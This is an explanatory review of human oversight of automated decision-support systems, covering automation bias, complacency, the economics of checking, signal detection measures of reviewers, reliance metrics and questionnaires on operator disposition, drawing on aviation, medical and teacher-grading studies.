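# Human oversight of automated decision-support systems and the role of operator disposition

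## What does it mean to oversee a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an alert, a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. For instance, hospital systems warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and facial-recognition systems propose a match for a person to confirm. The operator, or overseer, is the person who receives the output and can accept, change or reject it. Organisations keep an operator largely because the software is sometimes wrong and they expect the operator to notice.

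People who oversee decision-support systems often accept wrong recommendations without noticing the error, and some do so much more often than others. Since the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies people working with machines, have been asking why this happens and how much of the difference comes from the person, the training or the job.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the crew-alerting display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire, which they could check if they doubted the message. Virtually all of them shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards,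 the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Here the alerting display is the decision-support system and the pilot is the operator. Looking at the other five indicators would have been verification, which means consulting independent information before accepting a recommendation. Leaving the engine running would have been an override, which means rejecting or changing the system's recommendation. An operator can do either without the other. A pilot who verifies and finds a real fire should shut the engine down, while a pilot who ignores the display out of general distrust overrides it without verifying. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. More overriding doesn't always help, because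 a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong recommendation but also reject every right one.

### Errors of commission and omission

The pilots made an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

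Automation bias is the usual name for what lies behind both errors. The operator uses the system's output, or its silence, in place of their own search for and weighing of information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who ran much of the early research, described it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a wording that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, still uses as the formal definition. (A heuristic is a mental short cut.)

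Automation bias applies only where contrary evidence was available to the operator. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if the pilot had no way of knowing the instruction was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases in which the operator had an unreasonable workload. That exclusion is sensible but hard to apply, because an overloaded operator and a careless one can leave the same record of accepted recommendations.

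Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. An operator can be complacent for months without making an error if the software happens to be right. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. Romeo and Conti (2025) report this dispute in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, and then use the terms interchangeably. Jovchevski and colleagues instead distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they think resembles complacency, the operator never consults the contrary evidence, perhaps because other tasks are taking up their attention. In the strong form, the operator sees the evidence and defers to the system anyway.

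This distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rule that makes doctors open the patient's file should help a doctor who never looked at it, but it will do much less for one who looked, saw the contradiction and decided the computer must be right. Someone who sees only the final decision could not tell these two doctors apart.

People can also rely on a system too little. Researchers have documented that some people discard a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them, a pattern known as algorithm aversion.

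### An experiment with and without the aid

People also make mistakes without software, so estimating the harm it does requires a comparison group. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

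Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a more detailed comparison and published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a simple flight simulator for eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target the whole time while also watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into its red zone. Each session had 100 such events. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

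Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events for which it gave no alert (an average of 2.44), while students without an aid missed just over 3% of the same events. On another six events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives (about 65%). Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them, and nine followed all six.

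Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, against 83.7 for students without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on one event in five would have brought no benefit, though this is a rough extrapolation, since people might check more if the aid failed that often. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found similarly mixed effects for medical software. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software did not flag and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but correct alerts greatly reduced the number of prescribing errors.

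Professionals have more reason than undergraduates earning course credit to care about a gauge in the red, but they may not do better. The engine-fire pilots suggest this, as does a trial with doctors published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only one in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly. The size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic, because this was a laboratory task with an unusually abrupt failure and 38% of the participants were still in training.

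The averages don't show how much the students in the 1999 experiment differed from one another, even though they all had the same instructions, screen and aid. If every student had the same 65% chance of following each wrong directive, we would expect about 8% to follow all six and about 11% to follow two or fewer. The actual figures were 23% and 26%, so luck alone doesn't explain the differences.

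### What an effective overseer needs

The European Union's AI Act demands effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which raises the question of what "effective" means. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if they know this, are able to carry the action out and want to. That gives four conditions. An overseer is effective if and only if all four hold, to a degree that suits the context. Sterz and colleagues also work through which factors help or hinder each condition:

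| Condition | What it requires | Factors in the person | Factors in the system or the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Training, expertise | Options to intervene, adaptable software, time pressure |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it | Training, expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation, automation bias | Adaptable and understandable software, preselection of cases, job design, forming a view independently, accountability, time pressure |
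| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and follow through, which includes keeping attention on the task | Training, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation, automation bias | Job design, accountability |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk, as the role demands | Training, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation, automation bias | Job design, role conflicts, accountability |

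An overseer lacks causal power if the stop button does not work or if the workplace routinely disregards overrides. Self-control can fail without anyone misbehaving, because watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Intentions can also fail on their own. A racist overseeing a university admissions system could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires and use them to overrule the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

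Causal power depends mostly on the organisation. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the person and the job, and the table lists no software design feature that affects either. Epistemic access depends on nearly every factor in the table. Sterz and colleagues offer these factors as examples, drawn from argument and earlier research. They did not measure the factors against each other, so the table doesn't show which matters most. In the table, conscientiousness, exhaustion and job design all affect the same three conditions, so an organisation whose overseers fail on any of those conditions could have a hiring problem, a rest problem or a badly designed job.

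The engine-fire pilots had causal power, since they could have left the engine running, and presumably they wanted a safe flight. They knew the rule about needing further signs but failed to apply it to the message in front of them. Evidently, a person can know in general how to oversee a system and still lack epistemic access at the moment of decision.

Epistemic access also requires ability, which is easy to confuse with willingness. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which facial-recognition algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest on tests of face recognition. People vary widely in this skill, and being more suspicious does not improve it, so a reviewer who is poor at telling faces apart may pass a false match even after a long, suspicious look.

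### Four meanings of "disposition"

Operator disposition is a person's readiness to check and question a system's output. The term covers at least four different things, and two operators may have the same record because of different ones.

An operator's disposition can mean a personality trait, a characteristic that stays much the same over time and across situations. Conscientiousness is the obvious candidate for a trait that improves oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe conscientious people as self-disciplined, orderly and goal-directed, and say they "arguably" make better overseers.

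An attitude to technology is narrower than a general trait. A meticulous person may still assume that computers are right. Psychologists use the term "propensity to trust machines" for the trust a person has before knowing a particular system. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. However, Skitka asked about these beliefs after the session, so some students may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. Attitudes can also change, because a system's reputation and a person's experience with it both affect trust.

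Temporary states such as exhaustion can also affect oversight. The same nurse may question an alert at nine in the morning but accept it without checking at the end of a night shift.

Finally, readiness to question can be a learned habit of checking, which the job can strengthen or weaken. If weeks of checking turn up no errors, the operator gradually stops checking. The human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call this "learned carelessness".

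What an organisation should do depends on which meaning applies. Imagine an insurer whose software recommends paying or refusing claims. One assessor catches eight of ten wrong recommendations and a colleague catches three. If a trait explains the gap, the insurer should test applicants, because training will probably not change much. If the weaker assessor overrates the software, accurate information about its error rate might be enough. If the cause is fatigue, their results could reverse next week and a hiring test would pick out whoever had slept well, so the insurer would do better to change the rota. If the cause is habit, the insurer could give the weaker assessor practice with cases where the software fails, but it would also have to look at the job, because even a careful new recruit may become careless if they never meet an error.

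To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly, in different weeks and on different tasks. Each student in the 1999 experiment was observed in only one session, so the large individual differences are compatible with all four explanations. Skitka told Aviation Today at the time that the most immediate step available was to point out potential errors during training. She added that some people might be innately more vigilant than others, but that this was a matter for further research.

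## How much checking is enough, and why do people check too little?

An operator who verified every recommendation from a very reliable system would waste much of the working day. We can't say that someone checks too little without knowing how much checking would have been right. The usual answer from decision theory is that a check is worth making when (chance the system is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals the error) × (loss avoided) exceeds the value of the time it takes.

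Suppose that for the insurer with the claims software, each wrong decision costs €500, opening the file costs €5 in staff time, and an assessor who opens it notices 80% of errors. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × €500 = €8 on average, which is more than the €5 it costs. At a 1% error rate, it saves only €4, so it isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

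In practice people rarely know these numbers. Even an assessor who knows how often the software errs may misjudge the chance that a particular recommendation is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags nine of those ten along with 5% of the honest claims. It classifies about 95% of claims correctly, but it flags about 50 honest claims and only nine fraudulent ones, so roughly 85% of its fraud flags are wrong. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that over-reliance is often a case of base rate neglect. In this example, that would mean treating the 90% detection rate as the probability that a flag is right, and ignoring how rare fraud is. Their hypothesis draws on research on unaided judgement, and they propose an interface for testing it.

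A check is worthless if the operator can't recognise the error, or if nothing they might find would change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gives an example with language models as the deciders. An archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it, but the test lowers the expected loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven models still ran the test. One of them saw the source pass and made good choices afterwards, so anyone judging by the outcome would have missed the waste. Testing was the wrong choice in 32 of the paper's 74 scenarios.

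The cost of checking varies greatly between jobs. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this cost limits the use of AI more than the error rate does. If software copies names and amounts out of documents, a reviewer can compare each one with the original in seconds, so the software saves money even if people review everything. In work that needs a lot of judgement, checking an answer can cost nearly as much as producing it, and reviewing everything then eliminates the saving.

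People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in roughly this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, reports that people over-rely less when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. But the person who makes the effort often isn't the one who bears the loss. A check worth €8 to the insurer may be worth almost nothing to an assessor whom nobody will blame for following the software. Such an assessor may be acting sensibly in their own interest but checking far too little to protect the insurer and its customers.

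### Is it rational to check rarely?

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to blaming operators for complacency. *Complacency*, an article on the website of the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They argued that an operator with several things to watch should look at a reliable system only occasionally. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency unless an investigator can show that the operator looked less often than an ideal operator would have.

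In the insurance example, at a 1% error rate, an assessor who never opens a file lets through 10 errors in 1,000 claims, which costs €5,000. One who opens every file spends €5,000 on checking and still misses two errors, for a total cost of €6,000. Never checking is therefore the better policy. Yet an investigator looking into any of the 10 errors would find that the assessor hadn't opened the file, and would probably call them complacent.

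*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) describes a more surprising case in which a perfectly rational person makes worse decisions with AI advice but is still better off. The person must decide whether to treat a condition that is slight in 30% of cases, middling in 60% and severe in 10%. Treatment brings a benefit of 1 in slight cases and 3 in severe ones, but does 3 units of harm in middling ones. Without AI, the person investigates each case, which takes an average of 0.24 in effort, and gets an average benefit of 0.36 from treatment, for a net gain of 0.12. With an AI that identifies the severe cases without any effort from the person, the person treats those cases, for a benefit of 0.30 averaged over all cases. The person stops investigating the others because telling slight cases from middling ones would take more effort than it is worth. The decisions are 17.6% worse, but the net gain rises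 from 0.12 to 0.30. If the person is a doctor, though, the patients are the ones affected by the worse decisions, while the doctor benefits from the saved effort.

Some experimental evidence supports Moray and Inagaki. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the efficiency of different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, then applied the calculation to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it relatively inefficiently, but they improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. However, the model is an imperfect test of Moray and Inagaki's argument, because the argument depends on how reliable the automation is and the model's best strategy does not.

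Other researchers replied by measuring how much verification a task required. They worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to confirm a diagnosis, then recorded which ones each person opened. In the training experiments of Elin Bahner and colleagues, participants generally opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had verified it especially poorly. Records of what people looked at are much better evidence than a missed failure. But they don't fully answer the objection, because confirming a diagnosis completely may take more readings than are worth opening. Someone who opened four of five necessary readings could have made a reasonable trade-off.

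The objection is strong when checking takes a lot of time or effort and errors are rare, but much weaker when a glance is enough and a mistake could be serious, as with the engine-fire pilots.

### Ability and threshold

The checking rule covers only the mistake of accepting a wrong recommendation, but a reviewer can also reject a right one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, covers both mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight. It distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, or threshold, which is how much evidence of an error they need before reporting one.

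*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas. H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects (the hit rate) and FA is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects (the false-alarm rate):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer discriminates better, and a lower c means they reject more readily.

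Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewer A catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. Reviewer B is more sceptical, catching about 85% of the wrong ones and rejecting 20% of the right ones. Both have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are equally good at telling wrong from right. They differ in c, which is about 0.7 for A and −0.1 for B. Assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right outcome and that rejecting a right one produces an error:

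| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 47.5 | 190 |
| Total errors | 50 | 67.5 | 197.5 |

If all errors are equally bad, the organisation does best with no reviewer. A prevents 30 errors but introduces 47.5, so A is worth having only if a missed error is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful rejection (47.5 ÷ 30). B prevents 42.5 and introduces 190, so B is worth having only if a missed error is at least about 4.5 times as bad. B is better than A only if a missed error is more than about 11 times as bad, because B catches 12.5 more wrong recommendations but makes 142.5 more wrongful rejections. These figures don't include the reviewers' pay.

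For a missed cancer, a ratio of 11 could easily be too low. For a wrongly refused loan set against a wrongly granted one, it might be too high. The best threshold also depends on how rare errors are. According to the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

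$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{value at stake in a right output}}{\text{value at stake in a wrong output}}$$

The stakes for an output are the gain from handling it correctly plus the loss from mishandling it. In the example, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If the stakes are equal for right and wrong outputs, the reviewer should reject only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. If the stakes are 19 times as high for wrong outputs, any evidence that favours "wrong" is enough. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, A's threshold would be ideal if a missed error were about five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, and B's if it were about 23 times as bad.

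An operator's readiness to check has different effects from their readiness to reject. Opening the file gives a reviewer more evidence, which can raise sensitivity and reduce both kinds of error. General distrust only moves the threshold, so it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. An organisation that hired the most suspicious applicants could easily end up with reviewers who reject more recommendations without checking more of them.

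Sensitivity doesn't depend only on the reviewer, either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes between whether signs of trouble are available to the overseer in time and whether the overseer can notice them. Even a vigilant reviewer can't detect a sign that the screen doesn't show. Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfair outputs also requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. Without one, nobody can say which of the reviewer's rejections were hits and which were false alarms.

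Software design can also shift the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that offers recommendations with AI that helps people assess hypotheses, and warns that equal accuracy can hide a difference in how much evidence people demand. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this difference. An organisation that tracks only accuracy could therefore change its software without noticing that its reviewers now miss more errors and reject fewer correct answers.

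*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants also responded too little to the AI's predictions, yet they made less effort when the AI looked confident. People can therefore investigate too little while still trusting their own judgement too much, and telling them to be more sceptical of the AI would at most address the lack of effort.

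### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that relying on a system about as often as it is right, a common recommendation, is not enough, because it also matters which of the system's recommendations the operator accepts. If the software is right 80% of the time and an operator accepts 80% of its recommendations at random, then out of 100 recommendations they accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Their reliance matches the software's accuracy, but they make 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they had accepted everything.

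For the same reason, an override rate is not very informative on its own. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 papers reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the AI was right. The simplest two-sided measures account for this by counting both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Thirteen of the papers measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so the effects of interventions that make people more sceptical are only partly known.

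Researchers also differ in whether they divide the number of wrong recommendations people accepted by all cases or only by the number of wrong recommendations. Reviewer A accepted 20 wrong recommendations, which is 2% of all cases but 40% of the wrong ones. The 40% is more informative for judging oversight, because the 2% would shrink if the software improved, even if A did nothing differently.

A further problem is that agreement isn't the same as influence. An operator who would have reached the same wrong answer alone has not relied on the system in any interesting sense. To deal with this, researchers record the operator's own answer before showing the system's advice, and then record the final answer. There are eight possible combinations, which the simple measures and the newer ones classify differently:

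| First answer | System's advice | Final answer | Simple measure | Measure using the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
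| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The newer classification gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often operators switch to the system's answer when they start out wrong and the system is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the system is wrong. An operator who switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and holds firm in four of 10 cases of the second has a relative AI reliance of 75% and a relative self-reliance of 40%. An operator who never changed their mind would score 0% and 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

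Measuring these rates involves asking people for a first answer, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before accepting advice. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance but, used alone, can produce under-reliance. These experiments may therefore make people look more independent than they would be at work, where the recommendation is usually on the screen from the start. The participants are also mostly unlike real operators. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

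Wrong recommendations are rare in most jobs, so small samples are another difficulty. An overseer who meets three errors and catches them all has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, giving 3.5 ÷ 4, or about 88%. With this correction d′ can be calculated, but three errors are still far too few to judge an overseer.

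### How attention drifts away from a reliable system

Operators often skip a check without deciding to, because their attention is elsewhere. The checking rule does not cover these cases, because it is based on operators deciding each time whether to look. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias, concludes that the two overlap, with attention central to both, and presents a model of how this happens.

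The tendency to check a system too little, called complacency potential, depends on both the person and the system. People differ in personality and in their attitudes to technology, while systems differ in how reliable they are and how much of the work they take over. Researchers have built questionnaires that try to measure the person's contribution. The tendency does not always show in behaviour, since someone who thinks the software is excellent may still look at the gauges if there is nothing else to do.

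The task and temporary states such as fatigue then affect whether the tendency shows. When several tasks compete for attention, operators tend to attend to the manual ones, because those stop if neglected while the automated one carries on. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appeared under this kind of load in both experts and novices, and that simple practice did not eliminate it. Operators who neglect the automated task have less information than they need, so they may make an error of omission or commission if the system is wrong.

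The outcome then feeds back into the tendency in two ways. One is learned carelessness, which does not depend on software. Aerossurance recounts a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, in which railway workers walked back to their work site after lunch without having the line closed to trains. They had walked along the line earlier without incident, so they assumed it would be all right again. The other has the opposite effect, because an operator who discovers that the system has made a mistake trusts it less and checks more.

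At first, learned carelessness is hard to tell apart from the rational adjustment that Moray and Inagaki defend. If checks keep finding nothing, the system probably is reliable, and checking less makes sense. But people may draw that conclusion much too soon. In the insurer example, where the error rate is 2% and every check is worth making, an assessor who catches 80% of errors has about a 45% chance of opening 50 files in a row without finding an error. To be reasonably sure that the error rate was below the 1.25% break-even point, the assessor would need to check about 300 files without finding an error.

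The correcting loop is also the weaker of the two, because it works only if the operator finds out about the mistake, and an operator who has stopped looking mostly won't. A wrong recommendation that they accepted looks to them like another case that went smoothly, so it strengthens the careless habit. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial, for instance, never reported that the AI was getting worse. Occasional checks therefore have a value that the simple rule leaves out, because they give the operator information about how reliable the system is now, as well as a chance to catch the error in the current case.

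*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of human performance based on simple neural networks. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, along with the effects of variable reliability, more complex tasks, and returning control to the operator from time to time. If such a model can match the main findings, ordinary learning can explain why people in general become complacent, without assuming that they are lazy or trusting by character. Character could still explain why some people become more complacent than others.

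Parasuraman and Manzey's model is more useful for identifying factors to investigate than for predicting their effects. It includes the person, the system and the task but does not weight them, so it is consistent with either a large or a small effect of personality.

It does help to separate three routes to a commission error:

- The operator doesn't look at the contrary evidence.
- The operator looks but doesn't take it in, as when someone's eyes pass over a reading while they think about another task.
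- The operator takes it in and discounts it, perhaps because the software seems more likely to be right than the gauge.

Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias covers not looking at the evidence and discounting it. Looking at it without taking it in falls between the two, and is harder for organisations to monitor. Organisations can use a log of opened files to identify reviewers who never looked, but the entry is the same for someone who opened a file absent-mindedly as for someone who read it carefully and then deferred to the computer. Somebody has to ask these reviewers what was in the file to tell them apart. The absent-minded reviewer won't know and may need fewer competing tasks, while the deferential one will know and may need better information about when the software fails or more confidence that the employer will back an override.

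### Obvious errors that teachers left standing

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which checking took almost no effort. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, beside a list showing which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The experimenters told half the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

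Teachers given the harsh mark ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to this distance. With the lenient mark, the label made no clear difference. Teachers ended up an average of 1.94 points from the fair mark with the colleague's label and 1.82 with the AI's. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, but a separate test combining both groups confirmed that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

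In signal-detection terms, the AI label seems to have moved teachers' threshold for correcting a mark. The evidence was identical and easy to add up, so teachers who saw the label were probably no less able to tell that a harsh mark was wrong, but they were less willing to change it, or to change it by enough. Their willingness also depended on the direction of the error, so a single score for how much someone "trusts AI" would not have captured this pattern.

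Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark, which shows how well teachers marked better than counting how often they changed the recommendation. The recommended mark was a lenient 5 and the fair mark was 2. A teacher who lowered the 5 to a 4, one who lowered it to a 2 and one who raised it to a 7 would all have overridden the recommendation, but only the second would have corrected it, and the third would have made it worse. Leaving the 5 alone put a teacher three points from the fair mark, and the average distance was under two, so many teachers must have lowered it. But those who missed the fair mark tended to end up above it. Every mark teachers were shown was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often they would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one.

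Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers what they thought of the grader, and concluded that their views of its ability and responsibility explained much of the deference to harsh AI marks. This explanation is doubtful. The teachers answered after marking, so they may have been justifying the marks they had just given. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case, so it seems unlikely that they deferred to it because they thought it more competent.

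The teachers had little at stake, since the student was imaginary and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. In a real school they might take more care, or they might take less because they are tired and have many more scripts to mark. The label effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was small and uncertain among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to show a real difference between the groups, but they don't support the assumption that people who are comfortable with technology will be the best at questioning it.

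## Which personal characteristics predict who catches a wrong recommendation?

Several later studies of personal differences copied an experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes the set-up. Participants spent four 30-minute sessions at a flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. An automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults, and participants had to step in when it missed one. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants caught an average of 33% of the faults it missed, and in one block up to half of them caught none.

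That last figure is weaker evidence of differences between people than it seems. At the higher of the two reliability levels, a ten-minute block contained only two faults that the system missed. If everyone had the same 33% chance of catching each fault, about 45% of participants would miss both through luck alone (0.67 × 0.67). The students' results in Skitka's 1999 experiment are better evidence, because they varied more than luck would explain.

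To find out which characteristics matter, researchers usually give people a questionnaire and then count how many errors they catch. Luck causes trouble here too, because no questionnaire can predict it. The standard formula for the problem is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of questionnaire} \times \text{reliability of error count}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose a characteristic has a true correlation of 0.6 with catching errors. If the questionnaire measuring it has a reliability of 0.77, and the count of errors caught, which is based on a handful of errors, has a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.37. A characteristic can therefore be fairly important even if its observed correlation is modest, and a small study that finds no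 correlation is weak evidence that the characteristic doesn't matter.

### Questionnaires about automation

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale in 1993. People rate how strongly they agree with 16 statements, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Its premise is that someone with a favourable view of machines may decide early that a system is reliable and then stop examining it.

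Singh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between questionnaire scores for complacency potential and detection of automation failures in a simulator, but only among participants with high scores. Perhaps differences in attitude matter only among people who are already quite trusting. But splitting a sample in two gives researchers two chances to find a correlation, so this result needs more support than a correlation across the whole sample would. Prinzel describes the relationship as modest. He adds that Singh and colleagues found a similar one for energetic arousal (how alert and active a person feels), which is a state rather than a trait.

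Even a correlation of −0.4 across everyone would leave a lot of uncertainty about individuals. If we divided people into a better and a worse half on each measure, about 63% of those in the better half on the questionnaire would also be in the better half at catching errors, compared with 50% if the questionnaire had no predictive value.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) argued in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that the scale needed replacing. Some of its statements mention technology that few people still use, such as video recorders. More importantly, most of them are about trust, not about how busy people divide their attention. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements, which name no particular device and in many cases describe having a lot to do.

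In an online study, 475 people responded to the new statements, the old scale and several other scales. They also imagined being very busy in situations such as riding in a self-driving car, and said how often they would monitor the automation, from "never" to "constantly". These answers served as the outcome to predict. The ten statements turned out to form two separate scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about whether automation needs monitoring.

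| Questionnaire | Sample statement | Correlation with how often people said they would monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency Potential Rating Scale | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" | −0.08 |
| New scale: alleviating workload | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" | −0.07 |
| New scale: monitoring | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" | −0.38 |
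| Propensity to trust machines | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | −0.15 |
| Perfect automation schema: high expectations | "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" | −0.25 |
| Perfect automation schema: all-or-none beliefs | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" | −0.09 |

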